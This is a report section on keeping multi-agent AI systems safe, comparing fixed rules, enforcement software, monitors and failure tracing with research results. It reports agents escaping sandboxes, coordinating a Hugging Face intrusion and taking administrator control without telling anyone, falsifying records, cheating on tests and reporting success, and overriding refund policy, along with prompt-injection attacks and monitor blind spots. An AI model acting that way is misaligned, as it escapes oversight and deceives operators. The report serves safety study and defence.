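METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also used improvised message boards, and cites an August 2026 incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The report describes agents that coordinated across separate runs during the institute's cyber tests. This makes it less likely that the behaviour depended on one unreleased model or one company's server. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because these agents were also taking hacking tests.

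### Near-catastrophe or unusual test

Some observers consider the Hugging Face attack a near-catastrophe. Hundreds of agents carried out a serious intrusion that nobody had asked for. Many recognised that it was out of bounds, but none told a person. Most stopped for a reason METR could not identify, and Hugging Face later locked out the rest. OpenAI learned of its agents' role a week after the attack ended. By then, other agents had taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. On this view, the harm stayed limited because the agents were only trying to get a passing score, and a group with a more dangerous aim could have used the same access to do far more damage.

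Others give more weight to how narrow that aim was. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. METR's later findings partly support him. One agent held back from an action that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's servers, and the investigators found little reasoning by the agents about hiding from people. The conditions were also unusual. A very persistent research model was working with reduced safeguards on hacking tasks, many of them impossible, in tens of thousands of simultaneous runs. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe.

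The test conditions explain much of the attack's scale, but they explain the underlying behaviour less well. The first agent to try to break out was filling in a spreadsheet, and the first to write a note to other agents was looking for a protein file. Neither was taking a hacking test. Tasks also become impossible by accident in ordinary work, when a file is missing or a link is broken. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and does not treat the episode as only a failure of containment.

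However, the evidence does not support calling the incident a "near-catastrophe", because that depends on what the agents would have done next. They never found a way to fool the scorer they imagined, and METR did not examine whether they would have accepted more serious harm to do so. The incident does show that agents can organise a large attack without being told to, and that two companies' security teams can take days to work out who is behind it.

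## Why are fixed rules thought insufficient, and what can they still do?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past both kinds of fixed rule they were under, the written instructions for their test and the limits of their sandboxes. Written instructions, whether in a prompt or in a constitution used in training, work only if the model follows them. Software enforces sandboxes, permission lists, filters and tool blocks, so these work whatever the model decides, but only against actions that their designers covered.

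Even a single agent breaks clear instructions fairly often. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested customer-service agents for a simulated shop and airline. Agents running on leading closed models, with no safeguard beyond the prompt, scored 80.56% on average for following company policy. In one case, a customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. The policy allowed only the original payment method or a gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund anyway.

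There are four main arguments that fixed rules are not enough for a group of agents: nobody can foresee every case, rules get lost as they pass from one agent to another, a limit on each agent does not limit the group, and agents may follow one another instead of the rule. Some of these arguments apply much more to instructions than to enforced rules.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective with an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every possible situation. Economists have long held that nobody can write one. People can't think of every situation, it would cost too much to write down all the ones they can think of, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they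 expect to know more later.

Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase appears in its path after training. The reward includes no penalty for breaking vases, so the robot knocks it over. A person whose contract also left out vases would walk around it, because law and custom add implied terms to human contracts. A rule against breaking vases would not fully solve the problem. If the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, most people would accept a broken vase, unless the patients considered the vase sacred.

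More precise targets can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an example from economics in which a teacher whose pay depends on test scores neglects creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure.

The argument was about systems that follow a numerical reward, and it applies less to LLMs. Human writing contains many of the customs that fill gaps in contracts, so a model trained on large amounts of it would probably avoid the vase. But it may still fill a gap in a way the user did not want. In an example from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026), a user asks an agent to "handle" some payment requests, and the agent pays the overdue ones.

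Rules enforced by software can also be too narrow or too broad. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) asked OpenAI's o1 model to write such rules. Its rules against deleting critical configuration files tended to cover the files named in its examples and miss similar ones. For a robot arm, it turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering a plant.

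Rules are still useful, since people rely on incomplete contracts all the time, but someone has to settle the cases a contract leaves open. She and her colleagues built a program called ProvenanceGuard to do this. Before an agent uses a tool, a language model checks whether the choice of tool, the details and the reading of the request can all be traced to what the user said or to earlier results. If they can't, the program can block the action and ask the user. The researchers compared it with a model that simply judged each action, using 11 models in turn. ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of misaligned actions in one set of tests, compared with 44.3% for the simpler method, and 18.7% in another, compared with 32.4%.

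### Rules that get lost between agents

Li, Ma and colleagues named constraint drift in a May 2026 paper, *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. In their account, a safety rule has force only if the agent has the rule when it acts, the rule is tied to the permission the agent is using, someone can check the rule against the action's real effect, and the record later shows why the action was allowed. Drift occurs when any of these conditions weakens. The table follows a rule through the five places in a coding team where they expect drift.

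| Where the rule weakens | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A summary drops or blurs the rule | "Do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" |
| Delegation | A permission widens as agents pass it on | Permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit live settings |
| Messages and tools | Private data moves through channels that nobody checks | A secret access key appears in a message between two agents |
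| Records | The log shows the action but not its justification | Nobody can establish whether a deletion was authorised |
| Pursuit of a better score | An agent treats the rule as a cost worth paying | An agent deletes a failing test and reports success |

In the memory and delegation rows, rules get lost, as the ethical requirements did when Shen and colleagues' consultancy teams divided up their work. In the last row, agents break a rule they can still see. Many of Vaid's agents cheated despite an explicit ban, so reminding an agent of the rule would not be enough.

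Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, directly measured how requirements are lost when one agent hands work to another. In one of their examples, a reviewing agent notes that a summary can't go to an outside company until a security review approves it. The hand-off note mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing but doesn't treat this as a reason to wait, and asks to send the summary.

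The main experiment covered 1,296 runs with six model configurations. In every run the reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle, and the experimenters varied how the hand-off presented it.

| How the hand-off treated the obstacle | Obstacle lost its force | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Folded into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left for someone else to deal with | 76.7% | 60.8% |
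| Summarised over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

These figures overstate the danger in one respect. The experimenters had the next agent treat the hand-off as authoritative and not stop for mere warnings, so the set-up itself caused some of the forbidden actions. The tasks were also artificial, and summaries over several steps were simulated in a single model response. When the hand-off was a light summary, the obstacle lost its force in 25% of cases, but no forbidden action followed.

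Damaged hand-offs were surprisingly easy to repair. The experimenters took 64 hand-offs, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two set-ups for the next agent, which chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. When they added back an instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative, forbidden actions fell to zero. Adding back all of these except the instruction to stop reduced the rate to 7.0%. In a related test, the instruction to stop prevented every forbidden action on its own, while stating only the missing condition left the rate at 73.4%. A hand-off therefore needs to include an explicit instruction to stop as well as a description of the problem.

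Instructing the next agent in its prompt to check for authorisation worked almost as well. It then chose a forbidden action in 1.6% of runs, even though the hand-offs were still damaged. This is evidence against the view that written instructions achieve little, at least for agents under no pressure to break them.

Agents can lose other information at hand-off besides safety rules. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports losses of knowledge that the agents had worked out themselves, in all six models tested.

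### Ten hand-offs

Small losses add up over a long chain of hand-offs. If a rule has a 95% chance of surviving each hand-off, it has about a 90% chance of surviving two and about a 60% chance of surviving ten. To have a 95% chance of surviving ten, it would need about a 99.5% chance at each one.

This calculation assumes that each hand-off is independent of the others and that a lost rule never returns, but either assumption could be false. For example, agents might drop one rule in twenty at the first hand-off because of its wording and always keep the other nineteen, so that 95% of rules survive all ten hand-offs. An experiment with only one hand-off would find 95% survival whether or not hand-offs were independent, so an operator could not use it to predict survival after ten. Survival after ten hand-offs could also be below 60% if agents are more likely to drop a rule that an earlier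 summary has already softened.

If the operator restates the original rule to every agent, and each agent still overlooks it 5% of the time, the tenth agent has the rule with probability 0.95 instead of 0.60. The chance that all ten agents have it is still only 0.60, because none of them can overlook it. But when one agent misses the rule, the agents after it can still receive it from the operator. On average, 0.5 of the ten agents work without the rule, compared with 2.4 if it only passes from one agent to the next.

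Restating therefore helps most when the danger lies in one late step, such as publishing the finished code, and less when any of the ten agents could do the damage, such as by leaking a password.

### Limits on each agent and limits on the group

Suppose a shop's payment service can handle 1,000 requests a minute, and a permission list allows each agent to send 20. Fifty agents can use the service safely. If orchestrators start sub-agents that bring the total to 200 agents, the group can send 4,000 requests a minute and bring the service down, even though every agent stays within its limit.

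The operator could lower the limit to 5, so that 200 agents would send no more than 1,000 requests. But on a quiet day, ten agents could send only 50, or 5% of the capacity. Any fixed limit per agent risks being too loose for a large group or too tight for a small one, unless the operator knows how many agents there will be.

The payment service can avoid this problem by limiting the total, counting all requests and refusing any beyond 1,000 a minute. This rule is as fixed as the other, but it depends on a count that changes as the agents act. The service has to check and update the count in a single step. Otherwise, two agents that both see 100 requests remaining could each send 80 and exceed the limit. Similarly, a limit on the week's total spending would have caught the split orders at Reid and colleagues' imaginary retailer.

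A cap on the total does not determine who gets the capacity. A cap alone also would not have stopped the agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment from flooding the system with requests.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. For example, if one agent may read customer records and another may email outsiders, the two together could leak the records. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a program built to catch such combinations. It records which messages, files and tool results may have influenced each action, and can trace that influence from one agent to another. An operator can then write a rule that blocks any outgoing email influenced by both secret data and an untrusted document. The argument about totals is therefore a good argument against rules that cover only one agent at a time,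 but a fixed rule can also cover the whole group.

### Rules and the example of other agents

An agent reads an instruction alongside other text, which may suggest that nobody follows it. One agent in the Hugging Face attack carried on for this reason. Sun and colleagues tested two milder kinds of pressure. When the hand-off repeatedly described an obstacle as low risk, the obstacle lost its force in 76.4% of cases and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 33.3%. Agents could also treat an expired exception as a precedent for carrying on. These agents read about what others thought or had done rather than watching them, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about peer influence.

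When software enforces permissions, an agent without access to the payment database can't open it, however many of its peers say it should. This is the strongest reply to the argument from peer example. It also answers much of the argument about lost rules, because the software works even if the agent forgets them. But peers can still share ways to get past the software, as they did in July with the credentials for Hugging Face.

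### How well enforcement works

AgentSpec, built by Wang and colleagues, checks an agent's actions before they happen. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action instead, or have the model reconsider.

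Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent risky instructions of 25 kinds, and it tried to run 422 programs. Their hand-written rules flagged 333 of them, or 91% if we exclude two categories in which the code turned out not to contain the intended flaw. A person then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. With a simulated robot arm, the rules cut the rate of completed hazardous tasks from as high as 78.57% to zero in all ten categories. The share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell modestly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. The checks took a few milliseconds.

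Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks that they then tested, which gave the rules an advantage. Kamath and colleagues later tried AgentSpec on customer-service work, alongside their own system, Agent-C, which can also consult the shop's records. Across several open-weight models, the average score for keeping to policy was 37.79% with no safeguard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. For example, Agent-C lets an agent open an order only if the agent has identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer.

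Enforcement also raised the number of completed tasks in this test. With the Qwen3-32B model, the shop agent completed 25.52% of tasks without a safeguard, 37.39% with AgentSpec and 53.31% with Agent-C. Part of the rise comes from the scoring, which counted a task only if the agent had followed the policy. Kamath and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their system, Agent-C, beat AgentSpec. A perfect score means that the agents never broke the rules as written, but those rules may not have covered everything that mattered to the shop.

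The systems above mostly restrict single actions or their order. To defend against prompt injection, CaMeL instead restricts which text can influence an agent's plan. It splits the agent into two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program of the steps to take. The other reads emails, web pages and other outside text, but can't use tools. An instruction planted in an email might distort the second model's output, but it can't add a step to the program.

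Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that protecting each agent in this way does not protect the group. An orchestrator may include outside text in the assignment it gives to a sub-agent, which then treats that text as its user's request. In their demonstration, a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, still sent private data to an outsider. They also proved that any such team with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted text can be exposed in this way by some request. The proof assumes only that users can ask for ordinary sequences of steps. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and uses software to keep anything that came from a tool out of the instructions.

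The table shows how often planted instructions succeeded in 949 test cases for each model and defence.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

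The gap between agents was real, but protecting each agent separately had already stopped nearly all the attacks. However, CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate on a separate set of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. An operator using GPT-5.5 would therefore have given up useful work to stop attacks that never succeeded in this test. That could still be worthwhile, because the attacks were not adapted to each model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as general resistance, and cite a large study in which adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded against every leading model.

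CaMeL is also limited to preventing outsiders from redirecting an agent, so it does not address an agent that cheats to complete its own user's task.

Results for other enforcement systems are mixed. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the PCAS system raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across leading models. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its own checks on agents' actions. It also notes that developers usually propose an enforcement system together with their own benchmark, so the published figures are hard to compare.

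All these systems depend on someone writing the right rules. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee does not cover an unsafe action that the policy permits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats reliably translating ordinary language into enforceable rules as an open problem. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can write rules for Agent-C from plain descriptions, but o1's blanket ban on pouring shows how this can go wrong. Enforcement keeps a rule from being forgotten or argued away, but it does little about cases the rule's writer did not foresee.

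### Keeping rules as a shared state

Li and colleagues propose a way to combine enforcement with rules that change hands. They call it Constraint State Governance. Software keeps the current rules in one place outside the agents, and checks every critical action against them. It works as follows:

1. The software turns each safety rule into a signed record. The record contains a test that a program can run, and states where the rule applies, when it expires and which rules take priority.
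2. It keeps a current list of active rules, each agent's permissions, remaining budgets, labels on sensitive data and permissions that the operator has withdrawn.
3. An agent that wants to take a critical action submits it with a reference to the current list, the permission it received and evidence that the action is justified.
4. The software checks all of these. It then allows or blocks the action and adds the decision to a log that nobody can secretly alter.

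In Li and colleagues' example, a team has to fix a login fault without deleting any tests. The agent writing the repair may edit only the login folder, and a cleanup agent may remove only temporary files. If the cleanup agent tries to delete a test, the software blocks it, even if no agent mentioned the rule when handing over the work. Because the list includes remaining budgets, the same system could also limit the group's total use.

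Li and colleagues tested only part of the proposal. They calculated what a simple version of it would have removed from 4,979 recorded runs of AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems.

| Safeguard | Leaks in the final answer | Leaks between agents | Leaks in any channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 68.9% |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
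| Simple version of the proposal | 2.9% | 3.3% | 5.7% |

This clearly shows that a filter on the final answer misses most leaks. It is weaker evidence for the proposal, because no agents were running. A live team might have failed its task without the missing data, or found another way to pass it on. Li and colleagues' strictest version also removed all the information the final answers were allowed to contain, although a better-tuned version kept it. They did not test delegation, where permissions are supposed to pass safely from agent to agent.

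Other experiments support parts of the design. Sun and colleagues' agents stopped when the hand-off carried the complete rule, and multi-CaMeL kept track of untrusted data across a working team. Neither experiment tested the whole design, which may be slow in a large group. In the published procedure, every logged decision changes the reference that agents must submit. If a system followed this literally, one agent's action would make every other pending request outdated, and hundreds of agents could spend much of their time renewing requests. Li and colleagues call the procedure illustrative, so a working system might relax this requirement.

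They also accept that an instruction such as "be careful with this data" can't be turned into a test for a program to run, and that rules will sometimes conflict. They would send such cases to a person and keep the full checks for risky actions, such as deleting files or sending data outside the company. But the guarantee holds only if every critical action passes through the check, so designers have to know in advance which actions are critical. That can be hard to predict. OpenAI's agents, for example, built their message board on a server meant for supplying software.

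## Why is detection after the fact thought insufficient, and what can it still do?

When fixed rules miss a case, operators have to find the misbehaviour afterwards and repair it. Suppose the testing agent's note in the discount-code project, that a failing payment test is safe to ignore, turns out to have hidden a real fault. The repair has four stages:

1. **Noticing.** Someone realises that something is wrong, perhaps because customers complain of double charges.
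2. **Tracing.** An investigator finds the agent and the step that caused it, here the testing agent and its note.
3. **Stopping.** The operator removes the note and halts the agents that are acting on it.
4. **Undoing.** The operator corrects the work of every agent that read the note, and refunds the customers.

With a single agent, there is one record to search and one process to halt. In a group, other agents can keep reading the note during the first three stages, so every delay makes the fourth stage more work.

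### Growth between reviews

Suppose one agent starts to misbehave, the number of misbehaving agents doubles every 15 minutes, and a person reviews the logs every two hours. The growth between reviews is

growth = 2^(time between reviews / doubling time)

The number doubles every 15 minutes, so in two hours it grows 2⁸ = 256-fold. Hourly reviews would limit the growth to 16-fold and half-hourly reviews to fourfold. Tracing and stopping also take time. If they add an hour to the original two and the growth continues, the total is 4,096-fold.

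The 256-fold figure is the worst case, in which the first agent starts misbehaving just after a review. If it is equally likely to start at any time between two reviews, the reviewer finds 16 or fewer misbehaving agents half the time, and 46 on average.

The 15-minute figure is an assumption. For comparison, 53 agents posted on the main July message board within three hours of its first message. If the number of agents grew from one to 53 at a steady exponential rate, it would have doubled about every 31 minutes and grown 14-fold between reviews two hours apart. The count of 53 comes from one night and includes agents that posted whether or not they did harm.

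The calculation fails in a small group. Even if nothing slowed the growth, a group of twenty would have no agents left to take up the behaviour after about 65 minutes. The calculation also fails when most agents resist. If three-quarters of a large group never copy the behaviour and agents meet at random, only a quarter of contacts can spread it. Doubling then takes about an hour, and the behaviour grows fourfold between reviews. If agents give up the behaviour faster than they pass it on, it dies out, and a review every two hours may be frequent enough. Steady doubling also poorly describes the spread of a method posted where every agent can read it at once.

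### Noticing that something is wrong

Many failures produce no error message. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, with the effects of an early bad decision appearing only many steps later. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a simple monitor that checks the records agents already produce for execution errors and takes only about 7 millionths of a second per record. But when the researchers corrupted a tool call so that it still ran, the monitor's first layer flagged 3.2% of the altered records and 3.5% of the unaltered ones, so it did not detect the corruption.

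Monitors built on language models catch more misbehaviour, but their false alarms become a serious burden when it is rare. The best monitor in *StepShield* (2026) caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Because 8.1% of runs in the test set were rogue, about 60% of the monitor's alerts were correct. If only one run in 1,000 were rogue, the same monitor would flag about 95 rogue runs and nearly 5,600 harmless ones in every 100,000, so a reviewer would have to open about 60 alerts to find one real case.

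Waiting for the complete record of a run may improve detection only slightly. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored methods for telling failed runs from successful ones. On customer-service tasks, the best method with the finished record rated a failed run as more likely to have failed than a successful one 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among methods that read the record as the run progressed, the best score was 64.5%, averaged over four points up to the end of the run. On coding tasks, the corresponding figures were 85.0% and 81.8%.

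A reviewer who judges each agent's record separately can also miss harm that several agents cause together through actions that each look acceptable on their own.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

Operators often use one language model to monitor another. Suppose an agent meets 100 situations that each offer a harmful shortcut. It declines the 80 shortcuts it recognises as harmful and takes the other 20. A monitor with the same judgement would approve all 20. It would still score 80% on a test containing all 100 shortcuts, so the test would greatly overstate the monitor's value for this agent.

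The problem is smaller when an agent breaks a rule it can recognise. Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat even though it ran on the same model as the workers. Sharing a model therefore mainly makes errors of judgement harder to catch, such as METR's analysing agents tending to adopt the viewpoint of the attackers they were reading about.

Building a monitor on a different model only partly prevents it from sharing the agents' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Both studies compared answers to test questions, so they are indirect evidence about monitoring.

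*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested how well language models work as monitors. In its clearest case, a leak showed up as the wrong kind of value for the field an agent had asked for, as if a date field held an account number. A 20-line program could identify every leak, but nine language models averaged 60.9% accuracy, only a little better than guessing, and the best reached 70%. Adding one sentence that told the monitor to compare the value with the field raised accuracy to between 99.7% and 100%. The models could make the comparison but generally did not do so unprompted. An operator can easily fix such a weakness once someone has found it, but comparing the nine models with one another would not have revealed it.

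Tests can also hide a shared blind spot. Zhao and colleagues warn that if a developer uses a model to label the test cases and then tests the same model as an auditor, the developer is grading the model against its own labels.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Most research on tracing builds on Who&When, a dataset introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failed attempts at questions that require web searches, files or calculations. One hand-built team of agents produced 58 of them, and teams that software assembled for each question produced the other 126. Experts marked the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

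Even the experts found this hard. The three of them spent about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. At that pace, three people could trace about 13 failures in the two hours between reviews.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then had GPT-4o do the tracing. It was best at naming the responsible agent when it read the whole log at once, and got 53.5% right. It was best at finding the exact step when it read the log step by step, but got only 14.2% right. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy in finding the exact step fell to almost zero.

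Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model on more than 2,000 failures with known causes. Some were failed runs, where a language model corrected one step at a time and replayed the rest until the run succeeded. They made the others by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result if the run then failed.

Three methods from 2026 help a model decide where to look:

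- Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, follow an error through the run, pick up to four suspect steps, and have a model judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.
- Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, check whether an agent used the information it received correctly. This separates the agent that introduced an error from those that only repeated it.
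- Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, start from the final answer and follow the hand-offs backwards, so that the model reads less of the log.

The table shows accuracy on Who&When. Only the method from Luo and colleagues had access to the correct answer to each question, which can make tracing easier.

| Method | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: exact step | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: exact step |
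|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (2025) | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| AgenTracer (2025) | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.5% | 32.8% | 71.4% | 52.4% |

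The best methods now identify the right agent in about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases. They find the exact step in about half of the assembled teams' logs, which average 9 steps, and in about a third of the hand-built team's logs, which average 52. There are only 58 logs from the hand-built team, so one more correct answer adds 1.7 percentage points, and we can't tell from the table which of the 2026 methods is best.

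A stronger model did not help much by itself, and the form of the question can matter as much as the model. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the hand-built team's complete logs, it found the exact step in only 3.5% of them. Guo and colleagues used much the same approach but put the question as multiple choice to Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option, and got 24.1%.

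Some 2026 scores are much higher, but on easier cases. On another set of logs from the same type of hand-built team, Who&When Pro, Guo and colleagues found the exact step 80.9% of the time. *ReCast* (2026) explains that these logs come from successful runs that researchers made fail by inserting one error, whereas a natural failure may contain several mistakes, some of which the team later corrects. Accuracy also fell to 56.1% on altered runs with more than seven agent steps. On logs of natural failures averaging 156 steps, Luo and colleagues found the exact step at best 23.6% of the time. They came within five steps of it in 36.2% of cases, which would still save an investigator a lot of reading.

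Poor records limit how well any method can trace a failure to its source. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared logs containing only what each agent wrote with logs that also contained what it had read and how the team was set up. The fuller logs raised accuracy from 54% to 66% in identifying the agent responsible, and from 17% to 30% in identifying the exact step. Rerunning the team from suspect steps raised accuracy on the step to 33%. An operator has to decide to keep such records before anything goes wrong.

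The answer also depends on how researchers define responsibility. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent lets it through, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Under the Who&When definition, the blame usually falls on the agent that invented the fact. An operator may need to repair both agents.

All these benchmarks contain failures at ordinary tasks, where no agent tried to hide anything. Deliberate misconduct is probably harder to trace, since some of the agents in the July attack falsified their own records.

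### Stopping the spread and undoing it

Even after tracing the source, an operator may not be able to halt agents fast enough. Suppose the operator can find and halt ten misbehaving agents every 15 minutes, and the number remaining then doubles. If there are 20, halting ten leaves ten, which become 20 again. If there are 30, halting ten leaves 20, which become 40. To stop the spread, the operator has to start when there are fewer than 20 or pause the whole group, which also stops the work of agents that are behaving properly.

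Halting the agents also leaves their work in place. Vaid's agents kept copying cheats that a reviewer had rejected, because the code stayed in the shared record. Deleting the original may not be enough either, because other agents may have summarised it or built on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a repair can cover only the copies and consequences that someone has discovered. If two summaries repeat the false note about the payment test and the operator knows of only one, agents can pick up the error again from the other.

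*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) presents a method for repairing the damage from a faulty memory. Software traces the memory to the plans and actions that depended on it, keeps whatever has independent support, and repeats only the affected steps. In the paper's tests, this method recovered more cases than the alternatives. But someone has to identify the faulty memory first, and the system must have logged which memories influenced which actions. If a link is missing from the log, the repair misses some of the damage.

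Few systems offer even basic repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 included any way to return to an earlier state, and none of the works it analysed reported how well recovery worked or what resources it used. Returning an agent to an earlier state also does not undo its effects on outside systems. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists payment systems, mailboxes and remote services among the things not restored. A restored agent with no record of a payment may send it again.

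Replacing agents that have already seen the bad example may work better than correcting them, because notes from an exposed agent had little effect on a fresh one in Vaid's experiments. This assumes that nobody has trained the underlying model on the exposed agents' records.

### What later detection can still do

Detecting a failure after the fact can still prevent later ones. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave agent teams AgenTracer's explanations of their failed runs, the teams' performance rose by 4.8% to 14.2% over repeated attempts. But poor feedback can do harm. In the same experiment, CRITIC, an older self-correction method, lowered one team's accuracy by about 5%.

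An operator can improve a team without tracing every failure correctly. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that all three of their methods identified the agent most often at fault across the hand-built team's failures, which is enough to show which agent to retrain or replace. But the methods were often wrong about single runs, so they can't establish who was responsible for a particular incident. That requires good records and usually a human investigator. In July, OpenAI and METR were able to reconstruct which models had taken part in an incident, and how, because transcripts had been saved.

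Tracing has also become cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that tracing 1,228 failed runs with their method cost $1.90, so an operator could run it continuously instead of waiting for the next review. That would shorten the second stage, but it wouldn't help with failures nobody has noticed.

Later detection can prevent harm if actions take effect slowly. Suppose a shop holds every outgoing payment for three hours, reviews the queue every two hours, and needs half an hour to act on what it finds. The shop can then review each payment and stop a bad one before any money moves. The delay alone does not stop misbehaviour from spreading, because agents can copy one another's pending work. To prevent that, the operator would have to keep new work out of the shared record until the review, which slows the whole team.

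### Checks before an action

The alternative is to check each action before an agent carries it out. When this works, no repair is needed, but results from 2026 vary widely. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), checking tool calls in advance significantly reduced unsafe actions, with 2.2% false alarms. Agents completed 70.8% of their tasks with the check and 70.2% without any safeguard. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely more often when the check covered its planned action (6.8%) than when it covered only its text (2.4%).

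Other checks disrupt safe work far more. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of agents that control robots or simulated bodies, found that two checks on agents' plans wrongly stopped 18.4% and 26.8% of safe tasks. With the second check, the agent completed 45.2% of safe tasks, compared with 61.9% when unguarded. Most of the checks slowed the agent down, and the slowest made tasks take about 20 times as long. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that catch most attacks but also react to 29.3% of harmless runs.

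False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If a check wrongly stops 2.2% of actions and its errors are independent, an agent will face at least one false alarm in 67% of 50-action tasks. A false alarm from an advance check interrupts legitimate work and can hold up every agent in a team that is waiting for the result, whereas one from a later monitor takes up a reviewer's time. Advance checks are therefore most worthwhile for actions that nobody can reverse, such as payments and messages to outsiders, and harder to justify for edits that the operator can easily undo.

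Advance checks also miss some harm. Of 575 errors analysed from *StepGuard* (2026), one such check, 307 were false alarms and 268 were misses. The paper lists harm that emerges only from several steps together as an area for improvement. *DreamGuard* (2026) tries to anticipate such harm by tracking risk as a run develops. On one benchmark, it intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of cases. When it guarded a working agent built on GPT-5.1, it preserved 90.4% of the agent's usefulness but reached a safety rate of only 72.9%, leaving many failures that an operator could find only afterwards.

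## Can agents keep one another in line?

Agents in a team can see one another's work as it happens, so they might catch misbehaviour that no fixed rule covers, and do so before a later review would. Vaid found that a warning from an honest agent could sharply reduce cheating. In a large swarm at Google DeepMind, however, many agents gave warnings but could do little else.

### A hundred agents and a weak checker

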